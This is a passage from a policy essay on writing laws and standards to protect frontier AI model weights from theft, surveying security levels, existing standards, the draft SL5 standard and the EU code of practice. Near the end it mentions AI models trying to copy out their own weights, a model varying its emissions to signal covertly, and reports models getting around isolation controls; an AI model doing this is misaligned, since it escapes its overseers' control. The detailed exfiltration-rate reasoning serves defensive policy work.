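Most developers would probably install the default, because that is easier than persuading a regulator. A developer with an unusual design could still argue that its own measure is equivalent. The auditor could try to export a file through the software and look for other remote routes to the servers. A developer could meet this clause on paper too, for example by installing the restricted software but keeping an emergency administrator account that bypasses it. It could also submit a long argument for an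 "equivalent" measure to a regulator with too few experts to assess it.

The drafter also has to say whether installing the default software is enough to comply. If it is, the clause becomes a checklist with one item. If the objective also applies, a developer could install the software and still be in breach, for instance by ignoring a known flaw. The second reading gives companies less certainty, but it keeps them responsible for threats that the default doesn't stop. The invented clause should state this explicitly.

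Such combinations have precedents. The TSA's revised pipeline rules required companies to submit their own security plans within 90 days for the agency to approve, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022). The rules also named a specific control, multifactor authentication, but allowed "similar measures". Until the agency approved their plans, companies had to keep following the older, more prescriptive requirements. The agency set no deadline for its reviews. Any delay would matter more in AI, where a developer could release several models while it waited.

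The rules for US nuclear plants are closer to an attacker-capability target. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires operators to provide high assurance of protection against cyberattacks "up to and including the design basis threat", an attacker defined elsewhere in the rules. Operators must submit a cybersecurity plan, and the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published guidance in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010). A newer option for some plants, set out in the eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires a programme proportionate to the potential consequences of an attack. A target can work as law when a regulator also reviews how each company plans to meet it. The EU code also combines an objective with listed measures, but it lets each developer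 define the objective.

For remote access at SL3, the hybrid clause is the best of the three. An auditor can check the default measures, and the objective covers techniques that the drafter didn't foresee. At SL4 and above, testers can no longer imitate the attacker, so the regulator has to rely more on the default measures and its own review of the design.

### When attackers get better tools

RAND describes OC3 by both resources (ten professionals with up to $1 million) and examples, such as world-renowned criminal groups. AI tools let the same people do more, so the resources and the examples can end up describing attackers of different ability.

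Suppose AI lets each member of a criminal group do the work of ten people. A group of ten could then do the work of 100, the size of an OC4 operation, though it would still lack state powers. If the rule requires developers to withstand leading criminal groups, the requirement rises with the groups' abilities, and a developer that complied in January could be in breach by December without changing anything. If it instead requires them to withstand what ten professionals could do without AI, developers know what to build, but real criminals will soon be able to do more than the rule covers.

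RAND's definition doesn't specify whether the ten professionals have AI tools, or which year's tools, so a court would have to decide if a rule copied it. The $1 million budget is also ambiguous, since it buys more AI labour as prices fall.

A checklist also protects less well over time, because its requirements stay the same while attackers improve, and nothing in its text shows this. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* warns that evidence about past attacks may not hold in future. It gives the example of AI-generated audio and video that impersonates company leaders, which none of the controls in the review would prevent.

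A law could handle the drift by naming the groups that developers must stop and having an agency publish a dated description of what those groups can do. Developers would then have a fixed period to meet each new description. The duty would change as attackers' abilities changed, and companies would always know what the law required. The nuclear rule similarly puts the duty in one section and the threat in another. An AI regulator would have to revise its description far more often, perhaps several times a year, and would need access to intelligence about attackers. Developers can use AI for defence as well, so better tools for attackers won't necessarily make each level more expensive to reach.

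### Protecting the know-how behind the weights

A rule that covers only weights doesn't protect the methods that produced them. An intelligence agency that couldn't copy a developer's weights might instead steal the methods for training the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques, methods and designs that materially improve AI systems. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

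Their report defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five classes of attacker. It draws on 20 experts and lists 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include getting employees to reveal information in conversation and reading their screens over their shoulders. Protecting insights also requires a suitable security level for the weights, partly because someone who has the weights may be able to work out some of the methods behind them. The two levels needn't match, so a company might choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

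| Level | Examples of what it adds for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests, intrusion detection | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
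| ISL4 | Encryption that separates compartments, two-person access to the most sensitive insights, strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships | Likely to reshape the organisation |
| ISL5 | No one working across the top compartments, no remote work on insights, vetted staff, on-site living quarters | Severe |

The main difference from weight security is the use of compartments, which divide research into separate areas so that no single employee knows everything. Compartments make research harder for AI companies because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

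Both kinds of rule are harder to write for insights than for weights. Whether a developer meets a target is harder to observe, since an employee can give away an important idea in a short conversation that leaves no record. A checklist is harder to write because the same insight can exist as code, as a document and in someone's memory, and each needs different protection. For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to match controls to types of insight. Their experts disagreed about what belonged on the lists. Some with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing, were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential.

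A law would also have to define which ideas it covers. Weights are files that a developer can list, but research ideas range from trade secrets to methods that scientists would normally publish. The RAND team takes no position on which ideas companies should protect. A broad legal definition could restrict ordinary scientific exchange and some of the research that makes AI safer.

Starting with a firm requirement for weights and a lighter one for insights is therefore reasonable. The lighter one could, for example, require developers to identify their most sensitive insights, restrict each to a documented group of people and explain the choice to a regulator. An auditor could compare the list of names with the records of who opened the files. But a developer could still comply by listing only a few minor insights, so the regulator would need enough expertise to notice what was missing.

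## Checking whether existing cybersecurity standards protect model weights

A drafter who wants default controls in a rule can take them from published standards. Several list security measures that auditors already know how to check, and many companies are certified because their business customers ask for it. But a rule that adopts a standard also adopts its gaps, so the drafter first needs to know which systems the standard covers, whether it deals with model weights, which attackers it addresses and what a certificate proves.

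### General security standards

ISO/IEC 27001, whose current edition dates from 2022, is probably the best-known security standard. It requires an organisation to run an information security management system, which is a cycle of assessing risks, choosing controls, checking them and correcting faults. An annex lists 93 controls, from staff screening to encryption, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. The organisation also decides which parts of its business the system covers. A certificate shows that an auditor found a working process within that scope. The standard doesn't specify an attacker to defend against, and it applies to model weights only if the developer includes them in the scope.

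In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's controls meet the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' criteria for security, confidentiality and related matters. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period of months. The company designs its own controls and writes the description of its system. Anyone relying on a report should read that description first, because a report on a chatbot service may not cover the cluster where the company trains its models.

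NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a much more detailed document, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), which catalogues about a thousand controls and refinements of controls. Its list of threats includes foreign intelligence entities as well as human errors and natural disasters. The current version is Release 5.2.0 of August 2025, whose changes concern software updates and patches, not AI (NIST, 2025). NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page that the agency still maintains, showed no newer release in July 2026.

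No organisation applies every control in the SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST groups a selection of them into Low, Moderate and High baselines, according to how much damage a breach would do. Because the baselines are based on potential damage, an organisation can apply the High baseline in full without knowing whether it would stop an OC4 attacker. SP 800-53 has no certificate of its own, but US agencies use it to assess and authorise their systems.

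FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing commercial cloud services, issues certificates that draw on SP 800-53. A rule that required "FedRAMP High" would use a name the programme is retiring. Classes A to D are replacing Low, Moderate and High, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. After 11 June 2027 FedRAMP will accept no new certifications under the older system, called Rev5, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. The new system, 20x, opened to Class A applicants on 3 August 2026 and to Classes B and C on 31 August, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). For Class D, the successor to High, FedScoop reported only a pilot, planned for some time between October 2026 and March 2027.

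FedRAMP has also stopped setting most of the values that SP 800-53 leaves blank, such as how often to review user accounts, and now expects cloud providers to choose their own. It warns that a certificate never meant that the government as a whole had accepted a service's risks. FedRAMP assesses the service that agencies use, so the assessment can leave out a developer's training clusters and research copies of the weights.

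### Standards written for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the management-system approach to AI. Under it, an organisation sets a policy for AI, assesses how its systems could affect people and manages them through development and use. A certificate shows that this process exists. Security is one of many subjects the standard covers, so a developer could be certified while giving its weights only ordinary protection.

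ISO/IEC 27090 deals with attacks on AI systems. ISO published it on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's national standards body. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultancy's guide to the standard, it covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including model theft, with about a page of advice on each. The guide criticises the standard for largely disregarding insiders. ISO describes the standard as guidance, so it contains no requirements for an auditor to certify against.

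The European standards body ETSI has gone further and written requirements. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, contains 13 principles that run from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted. The standard mentions weights only once, requiring developers to "put proportionate protections in place" where training data or weights could be confidential. It doesn't specify what the protections should be proportionate to or name any class of attacker. A companion document explains how to assess conformity, so an outside assessor could check a developer against the baseline.

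NIST has two AI projects, and neither is finished. NIST recently renamed both because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The first, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft for any organisation that uses or develops AI. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but the project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as reviewing comments.

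The other project is a series of control overlays, which select and adapt SP 800-53 controls for particular uses of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists model weights among the components to protect and proposes five overlays, including one for AI developers. By late October 2026, NIST had issued only a concept paper and an outline. The outline (NIST, 2026) covers predictive AI, such as software that scores credit applications. A law can't yet refer to the developer overlay because NIST hasn't published a draft of it.

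The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a cybersecurity standard for the EU's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the May draft of what would become EN 18282, addresses the Act's high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, although others may use it. The draft covers "confidentiality attacks", including the extraction of model parameters, but describes them as attacks through a system's outputs, responses or interfaces. It leaves the conventional security of servers and networks to other standards, so it covers reconstructing a model by querying it but not copying the weights file from a server.

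Public comment on the draft of EN 18282 ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the German edition. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. To save time, CEN and CENELEC may skip the final vote on a well-supported draft and address comments in the next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. The standard takes legal effect only after the European Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the matching parts of the AI Act. That step took three months for a related standard on quality management, from July to October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. At the same pace, EN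 18282 would take legal effect around April 2027.

| Standard | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of weights | Attackers named | What a certificate proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2022 edition in use | Covered if the developer includes them | None | A security process works within a chosen boundary |
| SOC 2 | In use | Covered if the developer includes them | None | In an auditor's opinion, the company's own controls meet the criteria |
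| NIST SP 800-53 | Release 5.2.0 in use | No separate treatment | Foreign intelligence entities, among others | No certificate |
| FedRAMP High | Giving way to Class D | No separate treatment | Same as SP 800-53 | A cloud service passed FedRAMP's assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 edition in use | No separate treatment | None | A process for managing AI exists |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | Advice on model theft | Mostly outsiders | No certificate |
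| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | One mention | None | The developer meets a general baseline |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Lists models among the components to secure | Attackers who use AI | No certificate |
| NIST control overlays | Concept paper and one outline | Named as a component to protect | None so far | No certificate |
| EN 18282 | Draft, publication due January 2027 | Extraction through outputs and interfaces | Unauthorised third parties | Once cited, presumed conformity with part of the AI Act |

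### Five needs specific to weights

Weights differ from most corporate data in ways that create five needs. A developer has to know where every copy is, protect the weights while a model is running, and limit how fast data can leave. It also has to guard against its own staff and, for the most capable models, against states.

An inventory of model weights is hard to keep because there are so many copies. Training software saves snapshots of the weights as it runs. Engineers make compressed versions for cheaper hardware and fine-tuned versions for particular customers, and every machine that runs the model for users needs a copy in its memory. Most of the standards require or recommend an inventory of assets, and ETSI calls for a comprehensive one that includes the connections between assets. But a developer could still enter "flagship model" on a single line and omit the snapshots. The control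 that comes closest to requiring an inventory of copies is CM-12 in SP 800-53, which Megas and colleagues list as a reference for data inventories. Under CM-12, the organisation chooses a type of information, then records which machines store and process it and who has access to them. If a rule said that this information must include every version of the model weights, CM-12 would provide the necessary inventory.

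The Cyber AI Profile shows that drafters can easily overlook this. Its draft recommends including AI models in inventories, but only in the column on using AI for cyber defence. In the column on securing AI systems, the entry for the same inventory is that standard practices apply.

The standards do much less to protect weights in use. Encryption protects a stored file, but a server normally has to decrypt the weights in memory before it can compute with them, and an intruder who controls the server can read them there. Some newer chips offer confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps memory encrypted and releases the key only to approved software. SP 800-53 has general controls for separating programs and protecting memory, and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists protecting data in use as a desired outcome, but neither requires confidential computing. ISO/IEC 27001 leaves the use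 of encryption largely to the organisation's risk assessment, and the draft EN 18282 excludes the infrastructure where the problem arises.

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the files are large. The rate limit in ETSI's baseline applies to queries through a model's public interface and is meant to hinder reverse engineering, so it has no effect on someone copying files over an internal network. ISO/IEC 27001 includes a control on preventing data leakage, and SP 800-53 has one on preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data), with regular tests. Neither sets a maximum transfer speed. NIST left the exfiltration control out of its High baseline, so an organisation can apply that baseline in full without it. The Cyber AI Profile gives top priority to mapping network traffic and suggests separating the traffic of people, automated programs, AI tools and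 outsiders. That could help a developer notice a theft in progress but wouldn't slow it down.

The general standards address insider threats better than the AI-specific ones do. ISO/IEC 27001 covers staff screening, separation of duties and privileged accounts. SP 800-53 includes an insider-threat programme and a control called dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a sensitive action. NIST left dual authorisation out of its baselines too. The AI standards mostly concern outsiders. CEN-CENELEC borrows the AI Act's description of cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties, and an engineer with a valid login isn't obviously a third party. ETSI requires developers to limit each person's access in development environments to what that person needs, but its stated reason is to protect training data.

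No certificate in the table shows that a system would withstand an attack by a state. SP 800-53 tells organisations to consider foreign intelligence entities, but it doesn't specify how many specialist attackers a system should withstand or for how long. ETSI's baseline lets the operators of AI systems choose controls in view of cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". That test is reasonable for a company deciding how to protect its own property, but wrong for weights whose theft would mostly harm other people.

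### A certified developer with an unguarded exit

A security certificate can be accurate and still leave a need unmet. For example, a hypothetical developer could hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers its whole business, including the training cluster, where the weights of its best model take up two terabytes.

The company's risk assessment lists theft of these weights. Its security team decides to address this risk with encryption, multifactor authentication and software that scans emails and laptops for confidential material. This software also serves as the company's control against data leakage. The auditor reads the risk assessment, confirms that the measures match it, and checks that the software is running and that someone reviews the alerts. The auditor finds no problems, so the company keeps its certificate.

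The training cluster also has a connection of 100 gigabits per second to outside storage, because researchers import huge datasets. An intruder takes over an administrator's laptop, waits for the administrator to log in to the cluster, and sends the weights out over this connection. The weights are two terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits, so copying them takes 160 seconds. The leakage software doesn't detect the copying because the file never passes through an email or a laptop. The security team notices the unusual traffic half an hour later, which would be a quick response to many attacks, but the intruder already has the weights.

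If the cluster could send out no more than one megabyte per second in total, the same theft would take 23 days, and the team would have had time to stop it. The limit has to apply to the cluster as a whole, because if each of 500 servers could send one megabyte per second, a thief could split the file among them and finish in 67 minutes. It also has to cover every route, including backups and outside contractors' connections. The limit would inconvenience researchers who want to move large results elsewhere, so the company has a reason not to adopt it unless a rule requires it.

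The company had assessed the risk and chosen a control, as ISO/IEC 27001 requires. A stricter auditor might still have questioned the connection, but the standard sets no maximum speed to judge it against.

### Whether strict use of general standards would be enough

NIST's position partly supports relying on general standards. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the SP 800-53 controls as a common foundation for AI, using methods similar to those for any type of software. The draft Cyber AI Profile repeatedly notes that standard practices apply, and ISO's summary of ISO/IEC 27090 calls established cybersecurity practices essential. This fits RAND's finding that many attack vectors are routine. On this view, the invented developer had a good standard but applied it badly, and a law should require better use of existing standards instead of creating a new one.

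A clause that took this advice might read:

> A developer shall apply the High baseline of SP 800-53, together with the catalogue's controls on dual authorisation and exfiltration, to every system that stores model weights or can reach them.

This hypothetical clause would close several of the gaps. The developer could no longer exclude its research cluster. The High baseline includes CM-12, so the developer would also have to record where the weights are. Two people would have to approve sensitive actions. The hypothetical company would have had to test whether data could leave its cluster, and a competent test would have found the connection.

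Existing cybersecurity standards would probably be enough to protect model weights against hobbyists, lone professional hackers, and much of what criminal groups do. Most companies that lose data to such attackers have neglected something that a general standard already covers. Using existing standards is also cheap, since developers that sell to the US government may already have much of the documentation.

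This view is less convincing for the remaining needs. The clause doesn't require confidential computing or set a maximum transfer speed. It also leaves the blanks in SP 800-53 open, so the developer would decide which actions need two approvals and how often to test the exits. A regulator could fill in those values and add the missing measures, but that would amount to writing a control overlay for weights. Strictly applying a general standard therefore requires most of the specialised work it was meant to avoid, though the catalogue supplies a good vocabulary for that work. NIST's proposed developer overlay would do part of it by linking SP 800-53 controls to NIST's existing advice on secure AI development and misuse. The draft standard for SL5, the highest security level, is itself an overlay on SP 800-53.

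Even a well-written overlay wouldn't make the certificate sufficient against states. An auditor can confirm that the controls are in place, but an OC4 operation can spend a year looking for a route those controls don't block.

The drafter also has to decide which edition of a standard the law adopts. By a common convention, which ETSI uses for its own references, a dated reference means only that edition and an undated one means the latest. An undated reference to FedRAMP would have become looser in 2026 without any vote in the legislature, because the programme let cloud providers choose values that it used to set. Naming Rev5 High wouldn't have prevented this, because the change applies to Rev5 too. No new developer can obtain that certificate after 11 June 2027 either. A reference to the earlier Rev5 rules would have kept the older values, but FedRAMP starts enforcing the new rules in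 January 2027. SP 800-53 is a safer choice because NIST publishes numbered releases and an organisation can apply an old one without anyone's approval. A law could name Release 5.2.0, have the regulator set the values for weights, and require it to consider each new release within a fixed period.

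## Writing the controls for the highest level in the draft SL5 standard

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the fullest public attempt to turn one of RAND's levels into a written standard. The SL5 Task Force, a US group led by Lisa Thiergart, wrote it for the highest level, where the attacker may be a leading state pursuing one of its few top priorities. The draft contains 43 controls in 10 of SP 800-53's 20 families, along with construction requirements for data centres.

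### How the overlay works

Many SP 800-53 controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. One requires "access control vestibules" at locations the organisation chooses. A vestibule is a small space between two locked doors, which stops an intruder from slipping in behind someone with a pass. The SL5 draft fills the blank with every entrance and exit of the rooms that hold protected systems, and adds guidance that calls for interlocking doors, multifactor authentication and sensors to detect tailgating. The draft keeps NIST's original wording above its additions, so an auditor who knows the catalogue can see what is new.

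Where the catalogue isn't strict enough, the draft standard uses other documents. Its construction requirements follow ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive information. Much of the supply-chain section refers to another NIST publication, SP 800-161, and staff vetting follows the task force's own framework.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), an outside review by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this method. It found that none of the most widely used security standards was designed for AI training sites, and recommended adding overlays to proven catalogues such as SP 800-53 rather than writing a new standard from scratch.

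The controls assume that the hardened rooms, or Red Zones, contain a network with no connection to the outside. The weights sit in more isolated parts of that network, which the draft calls Weight Enclaves. Only software that the developer has tested and signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Researchers can experiment more freely on the rest of the internal network, where they use the model through an interface. But training models and studying their inner workings require direct access to the weights, so the people who do this work would face most of the inconvenience.

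Customers couldn't reach a model on this network over the internet. RAND's benchmark makes an exception to isolation for production use, but the draft prohibits external connections even for deployment. The draft therefore suits models a company uses for its own research better than models it sells.

### Four controls in detail

| Control in SP 800-53 | NIST's general requirement | What the SL5 draft adds | Attack it answers |
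|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions policies, PE-19(1) | Follow national policies on stray signals | Radio shielding around each Red Zone and dedicated power conditioning | Reading data from a computer's radio signals or power use |
| Prevent exfiltration, SC-7(10) | Stop data from leaving, and test this as often as the organisation decides | A hardware cap on the data that can leave an enclave | Copying the weights out unnoticed |
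| Hardware-enforced separation, SC-49 | Separate the parts of the system that the organisation chooses | AI chips whose protected memory the host server can't read | Taking over the server that feeds the chip |
| Personnel screening, PS-3 | Screen staff, and rescreen them when the organisation decides | Background disclosures for everyone, and rescreening every 13 to 18 months | Planting or recruiting an employee |

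The emissions control covers the faint radio signals that every working computer gives off, from which a well-equipped attacker may be able to recover data. Developers would have to shield the room and also put the systems that process protected models in shielded racks. These racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which leaves one ten-billionth of the original power. The draft SL5 standard also raises the possibility that an advanced model could vary its own emissions to communicate covertly. It leaves open whether a weaker specification for the racks would be enough.

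The exfiltration control limits how much data can leave, which general standards do not. Hardware enforces the limit, so it holds even if nobody notices the thief. The draft SL5 standard doesn't give a number for the limit and leaves each developer to choose one based on the size of its model and the expected threat.

By a rough calculation, the cap might have to be as low as 21 kilobytes per second. An OC5 operation can last years, and at that rate stealing a two-terabyte file would take about three years. At roughly four bytes per token, the cap would allow about 5,000 tokens per second, enough for 50 to 100 AI agents that each write 50 to 100 tokens per second. A developer that runs thousands of agents would need far more. To reduce the data leaving the enclave, the draft standard suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from answers before they are sent out, sending only combined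 results, or moving systems that use a lot of data inside.

A thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, which would shorten the theft from three years to nine months. If four enclaves held copies of the same model, the thief could take a quarter of the compressed file from each and finish in about ten weeks. The cap should therefore apply to all copies of a model together, but the draft doesn't specify this.

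Hardware-enforced separation protects weights while a model is running, when encryption of the stored file no longer helps. An AI accelerator, the specialised chip that does most of the computation, normally takes its instructions from an ordinary host server. Under the draft, the accelerator controls access to its own memory, so even an intruder with full privileges on the host couldn't read the weights in that memory. Related controls require the chip to prove its identity before it receives data and to run only signed code. Even with signed code, a compromised host could arrange many individually harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. The draft proposes firmware that checks the order of operations, but leaves open whether this is feasible for real training and inference.

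The task force sorts every position into one of five sensitivity levels according to its access. All staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and staff at the two highest levels are also interviewed, as are their referees. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. At least two authorised people must be present there at all times, so a state that recruited one of them would still have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

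### Why the slow measures come first

This first revision concentrates on measures that a company has to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and new organisational capabilities. The draft SL5 standard argues that companies can't retrofit these once the need is urgent, so keeping SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 means starting now. For example, a chip manufacturer has to include the security features before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. A developer that asks for them after the chips go on sale is too late for that generation.

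The aim is to make SL5 available to labs rather than impose it immediately. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart spoke of giving US labs the option of SL5 within three years. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit where the project began, adds that labs should be able to switch SL5 on within three to six months of deciding to. Nevo's proposed national sprint has much the same purpose but relies on public money.

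The case for starting early is strong for shielded buildings and redesigned chips but weaker for some other controls in the draft. For instance, within months a company could presumably require two approvals for sensitive actions, although building a staff that can work this way may take longer.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a more optimistic timeline. It proposes purpose-built facilities that would use strict partitions and data diodes (hardware that lets data flow in only one direction) to protect models from advanced state attackers, and states that such facilities could be built today with proven technologies. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, and they would only run finished models. The SL5 draft also covers training, which involves more staff and constantly changing code. Developers may therefore be able to protect a finished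 model against states some years before they can protect its training.

Even a quick start may come after SL5 is needed. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that, without a change of course, AI would probably reach the thresholds for automated AI research before developers reached SL5. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold, which suggests that this has already happened at Anthropic.

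### What companies may need from government

Staff vetting is the clearest case. The draft SL5 standard calls vetting by companies inherently limited, because they can check only the sources that private employers may lawfully use. It says that companies may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government, or new legislation to vet staff adequately. The draft also questions whether California's and Illinois's privacy laws allow companies to monitor staff closely enough, and it does not settle how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

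In other areas, government help would be useful but perhaps not essential. The US National Security Agency certifies network encryption devices that meet a higher standard than the draft requires, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them. The same restriction applies to the Trusted Foundry programme, which the draft suggests as a source for some chips.

Inspection is a harder problem. The US government accredits its own secure intelligence facilities, but the draft lets a developer's chief security officer or site security manager certify a Red Zone. The draft raises the question of whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A law requiring SL5 would need to provide an outside inspector and probably a legal route to government vetting. Without that route, the law might require something companies cannot lawfully achieve.

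### Using the draft in a rule

The draft has no official status. About 50 people took part in the task force, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security officials. Thiergart has since founded a separate organisation, Security Level 5, to continue the work. According to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page the research programme MATS uses to recruit fellows for the project, the team has drawn on more than 100 security specialists and is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs. The page doesn't name any lab that has adopted the standard or give any test results. It mentions many opportunities to spin out new organisations, so some of the people involved could benefit if SL5 became a requirement.

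US officials have shown interest in the SL5 draft. NIST (2026) put it on the agenda of a July workshop on AI data centre security, along with AI705, the team's separate overlay for secure work areas. The same session included talks on a RAND SL3 standard and on a framework from CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards. NIST also published its own draft analysis of threats to AI data centres and took comments until 25 September. None of this amounts to adopting the SL5 draft, although MATS lists work with NIST and the labs on voluntary industry standards among the team's next tasks.

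An auditor could check some of the controls with little dispute. Each connection between facilities needs two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Guards have to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the facility stores its material. An auditor could time a drill, read the rescreening dates and test whether a sample of chips keeps the host out of protected memory.

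Other controls leave most of the decision to the developer. The draft supplies specific values for only 19 of the 43. Some of the others have no blanks to fill in, but the draft sets no interval for exfiltration tests and lets developers define which actions need two approvals, though it emphasizes those involving weights or encryption keys. Ten of the controls mostly refer to SP 800-161's general advice on suppliers. The draft also tells developers to screen all incoming data for content that could corrupt or manipulate a model, but it acknowledges that the best available defences can't stop sophisticated attackers from getting such content through. An auditor could confirm that a developer runs a screening tool but couldn't confirm that it works.

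A lawmaker would also have to specify which demands are mandatory. Many of the strictest, including the cap on outgoing data, appear under the heading "SL5 Supplemental Guidance", and a company could argue that guidance isn't binding. Some are also hard to find. For example, the requirement for shielded racks is part of a control on purchasing contracts, where a building inspector might not look for it.

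A developer could meet all 43 controls and still fall well short of SL5, because the draft is only a partial overlay. For example, it has no controls yet from the families on audit logs and incident response. None of the 43 controls deals specifically with the management network, which administrators use to control the servers, although the Foundation for American Innovation warns that an intruder there could compromise a whole cluster. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information. Those requirements incorporate the outgoing FedRAMP High baseline, so the complete version will have to specify which edition applies.

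The largest design problem may be training across several sites. Each enclave has to stay within one facility and may not connect directly to another enclave. Any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. A company that trains one model in several data centres at once needs those sites to exchange large updates continually, which isn't possible by courier. The draft SL5 standard lists this as a key open question. Without a solution, the standard would push developers towards putting each training run in a single very large facility.

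Some critics doubt that any design could protect constantly used model weights for years against a top-priority state operation, as did some of RAND's experts. Nobody can stage a realistic test on that scale, so nobody can prove them wrong. Even so, the draft's controls would make theft slower and more expensive, and many would also help against weaker states.

A more practical objection is that companies will refuse the most burdensome measures, especially network isolation, and install weaker substitutes under the same name. Engineers who have worked for years on isolated networks report that the work is annoying but possible, and an early start would give companies time to make it more comfortable. Nobody has yet published figures for how much isolation would slow frontier AI research, but MATS is recruiting for a project to measure researchers' productivity on an isolated network.

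## Requiring a stated security goal in the EU code of practice

The SL5 draft is not binding, but the EU already has a law on the security of frontier models. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. Under the Act, a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Help with a biological attack is one example.

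The Act doesn't define "adequate", which could describe almost any of RAND's five levels. The code of practice narrows the meaning by requiring developers that follow it to state a security goal and meet it. The goal must specify the threat actors that the developer's protections are meant to stop.

### How a voluntary code supports a legal duty

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, these experts describe their safety and security chapter as one way to comply with part of the Act. A developer has the same legal duty under Article 55 whether or not it signs the code. If it signs, it can cite the code when the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, asks how it meets that duty; otherwise it must justify its own approach.

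The final text of July 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore find a developer's security inadequate even if it accepted that the developer had carried out every measure. A European standard with legal effect would give developers more certainty, and an earlier draft described the code as a possible bridge until one exists. EN 18282 is unlikely to replace the code because it addresses high-risk systems.

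This uncertainty makes the code harder to evade. The code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that barely protected its weights would therefore have a poor defence, even if it found a reading of the text that allowed this.

### Stating which attackers to stop

Commitment 6 of the code covers security. Under its first measure, Measure 6.1, the developer defines the threat actors that its protections are "intended to protect against", taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

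The measure requires the goal to cover threats "including" outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other threat actors the developer expects. The code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum, so a developer can't name only hobbyist hackers. Every signatory's goal must cover at least the outsiders and insiders that the glossary describes.

The outsiders are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. This is essentially the outside attacker in RAND's OC3 class, except that the budget is in euros instead of dollars.

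The definition of insiders is broader than RAND's. It covers senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have joined the company. It also covers AI models that try to copy their own weights out, and accidental leaks. Including AI models is sensible because, in internal tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them.

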